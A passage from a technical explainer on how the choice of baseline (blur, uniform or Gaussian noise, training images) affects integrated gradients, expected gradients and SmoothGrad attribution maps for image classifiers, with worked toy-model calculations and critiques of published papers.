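We can extend the two-pixel model to this row by subtracting the mean of the first three pixels from the mean of the last three. The slopes are −1/3 for each dark pixel and +1/3 for each bright one, so the model uses all six equally. With the three-pixel blur as the baseline, the two pixels at the edge between dark and bright each get an attribution of $1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/9$, and the other four get zero.

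The attributions sum to only 2/9 because the model's output on the blurred row is still 7/9. The blur leaves most of the evidence intact, and evidence that remains in the baseline can't receive any attribution.

The Distill article describes this as a bias towards high-frequency information, meaning places where brightness changes quickly. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly differ from the blurred baseline, so the map now misses smooth regions of any colour instead of regions of one colour. The middle of a killer whale's black flank stays black when blurred, so it is missing from the map again, along with smooth snow and clear sky. A map that outlines an object is also weak evidence that the network relies on outlines, because a network that uses the whole surface would produce the same map.

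The width of the blur determines how far from an edge a pixel can be and still get credit. Averaging over five pixels instead of three gives some distance to the second and fifth pixels as well. Fong and Vedaldi use $\sigma = 10$ pixels, and the Distill article uses 20 in its tests and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. With $\sigma = 20$, about 86% of the weight in each pixel's average comes from pixels within 40 pixels of it, so the centre of an evenly coloured object 200 pixels across would still barely change.

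A much wider blur reaches the centre too, but it turns the photograph into a nearly uniform image, so pixels close to that image's colour again get little or no attribution. In the six-pixel row, the limit is mid-grey, so each pixel gets 1/6 and the attributions sum to 1. This is the right answer only because the row contains no mid-grey pixels. For a photograph, the limiting colour also depends on how the program fills values beyond the borders. If it fills them with zeros in an encoding where zero is black, a very wide blur ends up black.

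No single width suits every photograph, because the right one depends on the size of the features the network uses, and these are what the user is trying to find out. Comparing maps at several widths helps, since a region that appears only at large widths is smooth at smaller scales. (Blur Integrated Gradients, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews, sharpens the image gradually along the whole path instead of using blur only for the starting image.)

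### Uniform noise

In the uniform baseline, each pixel value is drawn at random from the valid range with equal probability, independently of the input and of neighbouring pixels. A missing pixel is therefore one about which nothing is known, and the baseline contains no object or outline from the photograph.

The result depends on the draw. If the baseline in the two-pixel model is $(u_1, u_2)$, the attributions are

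$$IG_1 = (0 - u_1) \times (-1) = u_1, \qquad IG_2 = (1 - u_2) \times 1 = 1 - u_2$$

A draw of $(0.2, 0.3)$ gives the object 0.2 and the background 0.7, while a draw of $(0.9, 0.6)$ gives them 0.9 and 0.4. Which pixel looks more important depends on the random draw, even though the model weighs them equally.

Some values in a noise baseline will always fall close to the photograph's own values by chance. Each baseline value has a 10% chance of landing within 0.05 of the corresponding input value, unless the input value is near the ends of the range. In a 224 by 224 image, that would affect about 15,000 values. About 50 pixels would be affected in all three channels at once and would get almost no attribution, whatever their role. Another noise baseline would spare these pixels and suppress others. Averaging the maps from many baselines evens this out, which is the idea behind expected gradients.

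Noise doesn't treat all colours equally either. A random value falls below $x_i$ with probability $x_i$, at an average distance of $x_i/2$, and above it with probability $1 - x_i$, at an average distance of $(1 - x_i)/2$. The expected absolute distance is therefore

$$\frac{x_i^2 + (1 - x_i)^2}{2}$$

With a uniform noise baseline, the average distance between a pixel and its baseline is 0.5 for a black or white pixel and 0.25 for a mid-grey one. If the slopes are similar, black and white pixels get attributions about twice as large on average, the same ratio as with the maximum-distance baseline. A black pixel is never lighter than its baseline, but a mid-grey pixel is lighter in half the draws and darker in the other half, so its attribution changes sign at random.

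Goh and colleagues measured the resulting speckle on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their roughness score adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of a map at several scales. A single noise baseline gave rougher maps than a black one, scoring 1.62 against 1.52 for DenseNet121 and 1.54 against 1.51 for ResNet152. They used 50 steps for the integral, which convergence tests by Swain and Singhi suggest may be too few, so part of the roughness could be numerical error.

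The network also contributes to an unclear map. Margeloiu and colleagues used a uniform baseline for two versions of their skin-lesion classifier, one with ordinary training and one trained on images altered to mislead it. In their melanoma example, the ordinary network's map didn't follow the changes of colour within the lesion, while the other network's map was sharper and mostly did. Both maps used the same type of baseline, so noise in the baseline can't be the whole explanation for an unclear map. However, they judged the maps only by eye.

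### Gaussian noise around the input

The last of the four baselines adds random noise to the photograph itself:

$$x'_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in units of pixel brightness, whereas the $\sigma$ of a blur is a distance across the image. The Distill article takes this distribution from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. With this baseline, a missing pixel is one whose value is known only approximately.

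If the noise is unbounded, the distance $x_i - x'_i = -\varepsilon_i$ doesn't depend on the pixel's colour. Its average size is about $0.8\sigma$, but in a single draw the size and sign of every distance are random. In the two-pixel model the attributions are $\varepsilon_1$ and $-\varepsilon_2$, which reflect the noise and don't show which pixel matters more.

With small $\sigma$, the baseline is a slightly grainy copy of the photograph. The network probably gives both nearly the same score, in which case completeness makes the attributions sum to almost zero. The line between them is also so short that IG loses its advantage over the plain gradient. Goh and colleagues explain why when discussing their own method, SmoothTaylor, which also uses noisy copies. A ReLU network is linear within small zones of image space, so its gradient is constant within each zone. If the noise is too weak to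 leave the photograph's zone, every point on the line has the same gradient. Each pixel's IG attribution is then its gradient multiplied by a random number, which brings back the saturation problem that IG was meant to solve.

Larger noise moves the baseline out of the zone but pushes some values below 0 or above 1. The Distill article truncates the noise to the valid range. This can mean redrawing any value that falls outside the range, in which case the baseline approaches uniform noise as $\sigma$ grows, as the article states. It can also mean clipping the value to the nearest end of the range. With very large $\sigma$, clipping sends about half the values to 0 and half to 1, so the baseline does not approach uniform noise.

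The difference matters for dark objects even with moderate noise. If the program redraws, a black pixel's baseline is always lighter than the pixel, by about $0.8\sigma$ on average when $\sigma$ is small. If it clips, every negative draw becomes black, so half of the black pixels equal their baseline exactly and get an attribution of zero. The average distance also falls to about $0.4\sigma$. Clipping therefore brings back the baseline-colour blindness that Gaussian noise was meant to avoid, for a random half of the killer whale's black skin.

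The effect of $\sigma$ also depends on preprocessing. The Distill article uses $\sigma = 1$ in its tests. On a scale from 0 to 1 with redrawing, this gives close to uniform noise, and the baseline for a black pixel is only about 1.6 times as likely to be near black as near white. On a scale from −1 to 1, the ratio is about 7. Goh and colleagues argue that even on a fixed scale, the best amount of noise varies between images because the zones differ in size.

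### Images the network has never seen

Goh and colleagues object that a black baseline is unlike anything in the training data, and the same objection can be raised against noise and heavy blur. They call uniform noise an "unseen outlier" and conclude that explanations relative to it are no more meaningful than those relative to black. Fong and Vedaldi had a similar worry about deletion. They wanted to describe how a network behaves in normal use, where some inputs that produce strange outputs are very unlikely to occur.

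The objection matters because training does little to constrain a network's output for such images, so the network may assign a class to noise in which people see nothing. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, covered whole images with each of several common baselines and found that the classifier confidently predicted a class for most of these baselines. If a network labelled noise "jellyfish" with high confidence, a noise baseline would leave almost no difference in output to divide among the pixels of a jellyfish photograph.

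A gentler baseline doesn't solve this, because it leaves evidence in place. Picard and colleagues used the drop in a network's logits to measure how much information common baselines remove, and also measured how far those baselines move an image from the training data. The baselines that removed more information also moved the image farther. They were studying ablation tests, which replace an image piece by piece, but a fully replaced image is the same kind of image as an IG baseline. For Gaussian and blurred baselines, $\sigma$ controls this trade-off directly, since a small value keeps the photograph recognisable and a large one makes it unlike the training data.

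The Distill article replies that IG also runs the network on blends of the baseline and the input, and that these don't belong to the training distribution either, unless one makes a "strange convexity assumption". A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Photographs don't form a convex set, since averaging a photograph of a whale with one of a beach gives a double exposure. The usual sum with 100 steps uses gradients at 99 blends and at the input itself, but never at the baseline. Replacing a noise baseline with a real photograph doesn't make any of those blends a real photograph.

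The same difficulty occurs outside images. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) notes that even when baselines come from real data, points on the line between a baseline and the input can fall outside the data. Rounding every coordinate to a valid genetic value doesn't fix this, because the resulting combination of values may not occur in any observed person.

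The reply shows that noise isn't the only baseline that produces off-distribution images, but it doesn't show that such images are harmless. If the objection is sound, it counts against IG with any baseline, though some blends are stranger than others. Blending a photograph with black darkens it, and blending it with its own blurred copy makes it look soft or hazy, both of which happen with real cameras. Blending in a little noise makes the photograph grainy, but a blend that is mostly noise doesn't resemble anything in ImageNet.

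The early blends, which look most like the baseline, can contribute most to the attributions. Miglani and colleagues found that, with a zero baseline, most of the logit's rise came in about the first 28% of the line. If the same holds for noise, most of the total that IG divides among the pixels comes from images that are at least 70% noise. So the choice of baseline still matters, even though no baseline keeps the whole line realistic.

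Other researchers have changed the path instead. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) mentions paths built with image-generating diffusion models to keep the blends near the training distribution. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a method that follows curves through a learned model of the data. Both approaches still need a baseline, and both depend on a second network to model realistic images, so that network's errors can affect the map.

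## Expected gradients, the average over many baselines

Expected gradients (EG) averages integrated gradients (IG) attributions over many baselines drawn from a reference distribution, such as uniform noise or the training images. Erion, Janizek and colleagues introduced the method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). They argue that any single baseline is an arbitrary way to represent an unknown pixel value, so it's better to average over the values found in a dataset.

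The main problem with a single noise baseline is that each draw suppresses a different random set of pixels. Averaging over many draws fixes this. Depending on the model, it may also fix the missing attribution for pixels that match the baseline colour. If the baselines are drawn from Gaussian noise around the input, however, averaging can cancel most of what IG normally measures.

### Two integrals as one average

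Let $D$ be the reference distribution and $p_D(x')$ the density it gives to the baseline $x'$, and write $IG_i(x; x')$ for the IG attribution with that baseline. The average of the IG attributions is

$$EG_i(x) = \int IG_i(x; x')\, p_D(x')\, dx'$$

The IG attribution contains an integral of its own, which is itself an average over points spread evenly along the line from baseline to input. Both integrals can therefore become a single average over random pairs of a baseline and a point on its line:

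$$EG_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, and $U(0,1)$ means that every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. To estimate this, a program:

1. draws a baseline $x'$ from $D$ and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1;
2. blends the baseline and the input in that proportion, computes the gradient at the blend, and multiplies it by $x - x'$;
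3. repeats this $k$ times and averages the results.

Each sample needs one gradient, so EG with 500 samples takes about as much compute as IG with 500 steps. A user could instead use those 500 gradients to run IG on 10 baselines with 50 steps each, which would give 10 accurate maps rather than the 500 very crude ones that EG produces.

For the same compute, averaging many crude maps usually gives lower variance than averaging a few accurate ones. Let $V_b$ be the variance of a pixel's IG attribution between baselines, and $V_p$ the extra variance from using only one random point on each line from baseline to image. The variance of the final average is about $V_b/10$ with 10 accurate maps and $(V_b + V_p)/500$ with 500 crude ones. The 10 accurate maps give lower variance only if $V_p$ is more than 49 times $V_b$.

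### Slow convergence and a weaker check

The error of an average over random samples shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. In the two-pixel model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - x_1$, a uniform noise baseline $(u_1, u_2)$ gives the object pixel an attribution of $u_1$ at the input $(0, 1)$. The true average is 0.5, and a single sample is typically off by about 0.29. The typical error falls to 0.029 with 100 samples and to 0.003 with about 10,000. IG with a fixed baseline is exact after one step in this model.

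*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports the same pattern for a real network, where EG converges more slowly than IG with the same number of samples. The article leaves it to the user to decide whether avoiding colour blindness is worth the slower convergence.

Erion and colleagues found that 100 to 200 baselines were enough, judging by how little the attributions differed from those made with 1,000. They measured this on synthetic data with 60 features. The error at one pixel depends on how much the gradient times the distance from the baseline varies between samples, not on how many other pixels there are. That variation could be far greater for a deep image classifier, so the figure of 200 needs checking for each network.

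Completeness takes a new form. IG satisfies it for every baseline, so averaging both sides gives

$$\sum_i EG_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[f(x')\right]$$

The attributions now sum to the model's output for the input minus its mean output over the baselines. If $f$ is the probability of one ImageNet class and the baselines are training images, that mean should be close to 1/1,000, so the attributions add up to almost the whole predicted probability. If $f$ is a logit, there is no such value to expect for the mean.

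Completeness is a weaker test of convergence for expected gradients than for IG. In the two-pixel model, the noise baseline $(0.2, 0.3)$ gives attributions of 0.2 and 0.7, which sum to 0.9. This equals the difference between the model's output on the input, 1, and its output on that baseline, 0.1. A program that checked the sum against the outputs on the baselines it had drawn would find no error after one sample, although both attributions should be 0.5.

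Even checking against the mean output of a large separate set of baselines would reveal an error of only 0.1, because the errors in the two attributions partly cancel. One is 0.3 too low and the other is 0.2 too high. A better test is to compute the map twice with different random draws and compare the results.

Erion and colleagues also list symmetry among the axioms that EG inherits from IG. This requires the reference distribution to treat the two symmetric pixels alike. Suppose $f = x_1 + x_2$ and both pixels are white. The first has a mean of 0.7 in the reference distribution because photographs usually show sky there, while the second has a mean of 0.4. EG gives them 0.3 and 0.6, although the model treats them identically.

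### Where the blind spot goes

In a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, every slope is constant and EG reduces to

$$EG_i(x) = w_i \left(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i]\right)$$

This equals the IG attribution with the mean image as the baseline. For uniform noise the mean image is mid-grey, so in the two-pixel model averaging over thousands of noise baselines gives attributions of 0.5 and 0.5, the same as a single mid-grey baseline. A pixel equal to the mean gets zero because the positive and negative attributions it receives from individual samples cancel.

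In a linear model, averaging over a dataset gives zero attribution to any pixel that matches the baselines' mean colour, although Erion and colleagues claim that it "avoids forcing a particular pixel value to be unimportant". If the baselines are training photographs, that colour is roughly the brownish grey that an array of zeros represents in many ImageNet networks.

A nonlinear model can escape this. Consider a model with a single pixel,

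$$f(x) = 4(x - 0.5)^2$$

Suppose a model $f$ takes a single pixel and outputs 1 if it is black or white and 0 if it is mid-grey. Because there is only one pixel, completeness determines its attribution. For a mid-grey input and a baseline $x'$, the attribution is $f(0.5) - f(x')$.

| Baseline | Attribution of the mid-grey pixel |
|---|---|
| Black | −1 |
| White | −1 |
| Mid-grey, the mean of uniform noise | 0 |
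| EG over uniform noise | −1/3 |

The last row comes from averaging over all baseline values $u$:

$$EG(0.5) = 0 - \int_0^1 4(u - 0.5)^2\, du = -\frac{1}{3}$$

A grey input gets zero attribution with the mean baseline because that baseline is also grey. Expected gradients (EG) averages over baselines of every brightness. The model's score is lower for grey than for every other brightness, so the differences all have the same sign and don't cancel in the average.

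A short rearrangement shows what makes these two models different. Write $s_i$ for the average slope on the line from a particular baseline, $\bar{s}_i$ for the mean of $s_i$ over all baselines, and $\mu_i$ for the mean baseline value of the pixel. Then, for any model,

$$EG_i(x) = (x_i - \mu_i)\, \bar{s}_i - \mathrm{Cov}(x'_i, s_i)$$

The first term is zero when the pixel matches the mean colour, which is the familiar blind spot. The covariance measures whether the slope tends to be higher when the baseline pixel is brighter. In a linear model the slope never changes, so the covariance is zero. In the one-pixel model the slope $s = 4(u - 0.5)$ rises with $u$, and the covariance is 1/3.

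So a mean-coloured pixel gets credit only to the extent that its slope varies with its baseline value. If the slope stays about the same from one baseline to the next, the pixel gets almost no credit, even if the network depends heavily on it.

EG can also give zero at other colours. In the one-pixel model, values of about 0.21 and 0.79 get an attribution of zero because the output there equals the mean output of 1/3. These zeros are easier to defend than ordinary baseline-colour blindness because they reflect the model's behaviour. A pixel with one of these values affects the score no more than a random pixel would on average.

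### Gaussian noise around the input

Gaussian noise around the photograph turns out to be a strange choice of reference distribution. With $x' = x + \varepsilon$ and independent noise $\varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$, the distance $x_i - x'_i$ is $-\varepsilon_i$ and the blend is $x + (1 - \alpha)\varepsilon$. Putting both into the formula gives

$$EG_i(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \varepsilon_i \times \frac{\partial f(x + (1 - \alpha)\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

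The Distill article prints this formula without the minus sign. It correctly defines the noise as $x' - x$ but then uses it where $x - x'$ belongs. Its figures show absolute values, so they aren't affected, but a signed map made from the printed formula would have every sign reversed. The noise's symmetry around zero doesn't correct this, because the same $\varepsilon$ also appears inside the gradient.

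The mean of these baselines is the photograph itself, so each pixel equals its mean baseline value and the first term of the rearranged formula is zero for every pixel. If the model is linear, the covariance is also zero, and EG attributes zero to every pixel.

In the two-pixel model, the single-baseline attributions, $\varepsilon_1$ and $-\varepsilon_2$, both average to zero even though the output depends entirely on these two pixels. Averaging over 500 samples would give random values of around $0.045\sigma$. Because each map is scaled to its own 99th percentile, these values would look like ordinary speckle, and the user might not realise that the true map is blank.

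For a smooth nonlinear model, Stein's lemma shows what is left. The lemma states that for Gaussian noise and a well-behaved function $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i\, g(\varepsilon)] = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial \varepsilon_i}\right]$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at the blend. Differentiating it once more brings out a factor of $1 - \alpha$:

$$EG_i(x) = -\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[(1 - \alpha)\, \frac{\partial^2 f(x + (1 - \alpha)\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i^2}\right]$$

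For small $\sigma$ this is about $-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$ times the second derivative at the photograph. The map now shows how sharply the output curves as a pixel changes, rather than how strongly it rises or falls. A pixel gets a positive attribution if moving it either way tends to lower the score, and a negative one if doing so tends to raise it. If the score changes linearly with a pixel, that pixel gets zero attribution, however steep the slope is.

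By completeness, these attributions sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(x + \varepsilon)]$, the average drop in the score when the photograph becomes grainy. That may be worth knowing, but it doesn't identify which pixels produced the score. For example, if $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $x = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the pixel is responsible for the whole output of 2, but its attribution is practically zero because the noise never reaches the bend at 0.

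Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) nevertheless recommend this kind of noise in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*. They want the distances to be similar for all pixels, to avoid favouring certain colours, and suggest noise with zero mean and small variance. They also say that averaging over many such baselines neutralises the remaining bias.

Their own appendix shows the cost. It expands an IG attribution to second order as

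$$-\left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \Delta_i + \frac{1}{2} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2} \Delta_i^2 + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j} \Delta_i \Delta_j \right)$$

where $\Delta = x' - x$. If the $\Delta_i$ are independent with a mean of zero, the first and last terms average to zero and only the curvature term survives. The averaging that Deng and colleagues rely on to remove the bias also removes the first-order effect of every pixel.

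Truncating the noise to the valid pixel range partly fixes the method, because the mean baseline then differs from the photograph at pixels near the ends of the range. If the program redraws invalid values and $\sigma$ is small, both pixels in the two-pixel model get an attribution of about $0.8\sigma$. Truncation doesn't help with mid-grey pixels. If a Gaussian EG map looks sensible, the truncation may therefore be the reason.

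### The resemblance to SmoothGrad

Gaussian EG looks a lot like SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues that averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph:

$$SG_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

The noise is usually mild. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values.

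The Distill article compares EG with a variant of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy image, $x_i + \varepsilon_i$. It calls the two methods "quite similar" but names two differences. SmoothGrad takes the gradient at the noisy image, while EG takes it at a random point between the noisy image and the original photograph. EG also multiplies the gradient by the noise alone.

The second difference matters much more than the word "similar" suggests, because the noise averages to zero and the photograph doesn't. The two-pixel model makes this plain:

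| Method | Object pixel | Background pixel |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | −1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad times the noisy image | 0 | 1 |
| EG, untruncated Gaussian noise around the input | 0 | 0 |
| EG, uniform noise | 0.5 | 0.5 |

SmoothGrad recovers the model's two slopes. Multiplying them by the image gives the same map as IG with a black baseline, which also misses the black object. Gaussian EG gives neither pixel any attribution, so an explanation of why SmoothGrad maps look good doesn't automatically apply to EG.

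Smilkov and colleagues also combined SmoothGrad with IG and found the resulting maps more visually coherent. This too differs from EG, because it adds noise to the photograph and keeps the baseline fixed. The average distance is therefore still $x_i - x'_i$. In a linear model the attributions don't change, and a black object still gets zero attribution from a black baseline.

Truncation is also an issue for SmoothGrad. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the method as keeping every noisy copy within the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) describes noisy copies that leave the range, and argues that these add extra noise to the map. It measures this by the probability of an invalid value, which it puts at up to 12.62%. When comparing SmoothGrad maps from two programs, it helps to check which version each one uses.

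### Why the averaged maps look smooth

The Distill article suggests that SmoothGrad maps look smooth because independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have almost the same value, so a network that uses one hardly needs the others. The article proposes that once noise removes this redundancy, the network can no longer rely on just one pixel of a correlated group.

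This can't be true of every network, because the noise doesn't change the network's weights. If the output doesn't depend on a pixel, adding noise won't change that. For example, if $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, SmoothGrad and expected gradients with any reference distribution both give the second pixel zero attribution, no matter how similar the two pixels are in real photographs.

Independent noise can spread credit between neighbouring pixels when a network uses whichever is larger, as the max pooling steps in many image classifiers do. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(0.60, 0.59)$, the plain gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. If both pixels get independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, each is the larger about half the time, and SmoothGrad gives both close to 0.5. If both get the same noise, the first is always larger and the result is still 1 and 0.

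A simpler explanation, which assumes nothing about neighbouring pixels, is that averaging over nearby images evens out fluctuations in the gradients. Smilkov and colleagues observed that gradients fluctuate strongly under changes too small for people to see. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* similarly explains that the noise in the gradients cancels while the main signal remains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that, under mild conditions, the signed SmoothGrad average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at $x$ is the mean of $f(x + \varepsilon)$.

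*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that SmoothGrad makes the gradient smooth. It rewrites SmoothGrad's average as approximately the plain gradient plus a series of higher-order derivatives. For a function that such a series describes well, this is consistent with smoothing, because the series is another way to write the gradient of the smoothed model. The series is misleading for a ReLU network. The average changes when noise moves the input into another linear region, but the series doesn't include this effect because all higher derivatives are zero inside each region.

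Smoothing the model guarantees that the map changes little when the photograph changes a little, but the map may still not look smooth, because neighbouring pixels within one map can have different attributions. For their attributions to be similar, the fluctuations that cancel must also differ from pixel to pixel, which is plausible for speckle but depends on the network.

Averaging away the fluctuations is probably the main effect, and the independence of the noise between pixels probably also helps in networks that pick between neighbours. Adding the same noise to every pixel in a patch would help to separate the two effects, because it would keep the averaging but remove the independence within each patch. Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding noise to the images during training made the maps cleaner, and that adding it both during training and when computing the maps gave the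 most coherent results, which fits either explanation.

### The evidence from 2019

Erion and colleagues compared EG with IG on 18 benchmarks using synthetic data. The data had 60 zero-mean features, some in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99, and the label was a linear function of the features. Each benchmark removes or keeps features in the order of their attributions and measures how the model responds. EG scored higher than IG on 17 of the 18 (reported $p = 7.2 \times 10^{-5}$).

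The margins between EG and IG are small. On the first benchmark, EG scored 3.731 and IG 3.667, while plain gradients scored 0.096 and a random ranking 0.033. The p-value also overstates the strength of the evidence, because the binomial test treats the 18 benchmarks as independent, but all of them used the same data and many differ only in how they fill in a removed feature.

The benchmarks also provide little evidence about colour blindness. The features are centred on zero, so the usual IG baseline of zeros is already the mean of the data. If the trained model was close to the linear rule behind the labels, EG and IG should have given nearly the same attributions, and the scores suggest that they did. On a second dataset, without the correlated groups, EG came first or tied on all 18, again by small margins.

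For images, Erion and colleagues showed Inception V4 maps made with 200 samples for EG and 200 steps for IG. IG with a black baseline left black pixels dark. This confirms the problem with black, but a single mean-coloured baseline would also have given those pixels some credit, so the comparison doesn't show that averaging was necessary. (The Distill article's own ablation results belong with the other tests that compare baselines.)

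Erion et al. developed EG mainly for use during training. They add a penalty to the training loss for undesirable attributions, such as very different attributions for neighbouring pixels. Doing this with IG takes many extra gradients at every step, and they cite earlier work in which training took up to 30 times as long. With EG, one sample per image per step was enough for their image networks. The baseline can be another image from the same training batch, so the program doesn't have to load more data.

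The penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, from 93% to 85%, but the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the original when the test images were very noisy. A weaker penalty kept accuracy at 92.5% but improved robustness only modestly, and penalising plain gradients helped about as much.

One sample per step may be enough for training, but a map needs more. Erion and colleagues used 100 samples for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 maps. They argue that single samples work in training because their effects are averaged over many steps, but this averages the penalties, not the attributions. In the two-pixel model with uniform noise, the true EG attributions are equal, so a smoothness penalty on them would be zero. Single-sample attributions differ by 1/3 on average, so the penalty on them is positive on average. Training with one sample therefore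 also discourages attributions that vary from baseline to baseline.

### Sampling baselines along one line

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) takes all the baselines from a single line to avoid the computation that random sampling requires. The user chooses an initial baseline $x'$, such as black, and the method averages IG over baselines at random points between $x'$ and the input. If $x'$ is black, these baselines are darkened copies of the photograph.

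A baseline a fraction $s$ of the way along the line only uses the gradients from $s$ to 1. A gradient at position $\alpha$ therefore counts for every baseline that lies before it. If the baselines are spread evenly, that is a fraction $\alpha$ of them, and the average becomes

$$PSIG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \alpha\, \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

This is ordinary IG with more weight on gradients near the input. It needs no random draws and takes the same amount of compute as IG. For smooth models, its error with $m$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, compared with $1/\sqrt{m}$ for random sampling. The attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the mean output along the line.

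The method achieves its saving by giving up the variety of baselines that made EG useful. It keeps the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a black pixel still gets zero attribution when the initial baseline is black. In the two-pixel model, the object gets 0 and the background gets 0.5. The method is formally a special case of EG, as Kamalov and colleagues note, but the user still has to choose $x'$.

They also claim that the method is more stable. If each gradient contains independent random noise, the weights reduce the variance of an attribution to a third. They confirmed this by adding such noise to the gradients of three functions with three variables each. But the weights also shrink the attribution itself. When the slope is constant, the attribution falls by half while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise becomes about 15% larger relative to the attribution.

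Saturation makes the weighting look even worse for image classifiers. In the Inception V3 measurements by Miglani and colleagues, most of the logit's rise came in about the first 28% of the line, where path-sampled IG gives the gradients weights below 0.28. The rest of the line, where the logit is nearly flat, gets weights of up to 1. Kamalov and colleagues regard the low early weights as a filter against noise near the baseline, but in a saturating network these weights also suppress the gradients that account for most of the prediction.

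## Which images to average over

Expected gradients (EG) replaces the choice of a single baseline with the choice of a reference distribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises the question of whether this only postpones the problem. Like Erion and colleagues, it uses the training images as the reference distribution.

Other papers use "EG" for different choices of references. *FRInGe* averages over eight references from a fixed pool, with 16 integration steps for each. Some studies draw references only from certain classes, and at least one uses no training images. A result reported for "EG" therefore applies only to the references used to produce it.

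### The case for training images

Supervised learning assumes that the training images and the images a network is later used on come from the same distribution. If they do, there is no need to invent a distribution for missing pixels, according to the Distill article. The true distribution is unknown, but every training image is a sample from it.

Uniform noise ignores the similarity between neighbouring pixels. A model that responds to contrast shows why this matters:

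$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_2 - x_1)^2$$

At the input $(0, 1)$ the output is 1. Suppose the two pixels are always equal in the reference images, with brightness spread evenly from black to white. The output on every reference is then 0, and EG gives each pixel 1/2. With independent noise, the two reference pixels usually differ, which creates false edges. These raise the mean output on the references to 1/6, which reduces the credit for the real edge to 5/12 per pixel.

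This advantage depends on the model combining pixels. If the output is a sum of separate functions, $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, the EG attribution is

$$EG_i(x) = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\left[g_i(x'_i)\right]$$

which depends on how pixel $i$ varies across the references but not on how it varies with its neighbours. For such a model, shuffling each pixel's values among the training images would turn the images into noise without changing the map. Image classifiers do combine neighbouring pixels, starting with edge filters in their early layers, so the argument has some force for them.

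A photograph used as a baseline keeps part of its advantage over noise when it is blended with the input. The blend isn't a realistic scene, as *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) also illustrates, but its neighbouring pixels are still similar, so it lacks the speckle that noise would add.

Each reference is also unrelated to the input. In *IG2*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) want a baseline that the network assigns to a different class, that looks like the training data, and that is related to the input. They draw EG's references from other classes and say that these fail only the last condition.

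To illustrate the problem, they moved a handwritten 1 to several positions and explained it against images of 7s. The place where an extra stroke would turn the 1 into a 7 moves with the digit. Their own method constructs a baseline for each input, and its map followed that place, while EG's map mostly showed pixel-by-pixel differences between the 1 and the 7s. This is a reasonable criticism of EG's comparison, although it relies on human intuition about which parts of an image should matter to a network.

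### Filling in whole images or only the missing pixels

If someone covers the lower half of a killer whale photograph, marginal filling ignores the visible pixels and fills the gap from a random training image, perhaps with a kitchen floor. Conditional filling takes the visible pixels into account, so it would fill the gap with more whale and sea.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare the two approaches for Shapley values, calling them "interventional" and "observational". Shapley values measure how a model's expected output changes as features become known one at a time. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing these values, notes that "marginal" and "conditional" are now common names for the two approaches.

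EG blends all the pixels at once, while marginal Shapley values are calculated by replacing some of them. But both methods draw each reference independently of the input. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, Chen and colleagues give the marginal Shapley value as $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is also the EG attribution.

The choice matters most for a pixel the model ignores. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and let both pixels of the input be white. Both have a mean of 0.5 in the training images, but they are correlated, so that seeing one white pixel raises the expected value of the other to 0.9. EG gives the pixels 0.5 and 0. The conditional Shapley values average over the two orders in which the pixels can become known:

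$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.9)\right] = 0.3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.9 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\right] = 0.2$$

The second pixel gets 40% of the credit because it predicts the first, even though changing it would never change the output.

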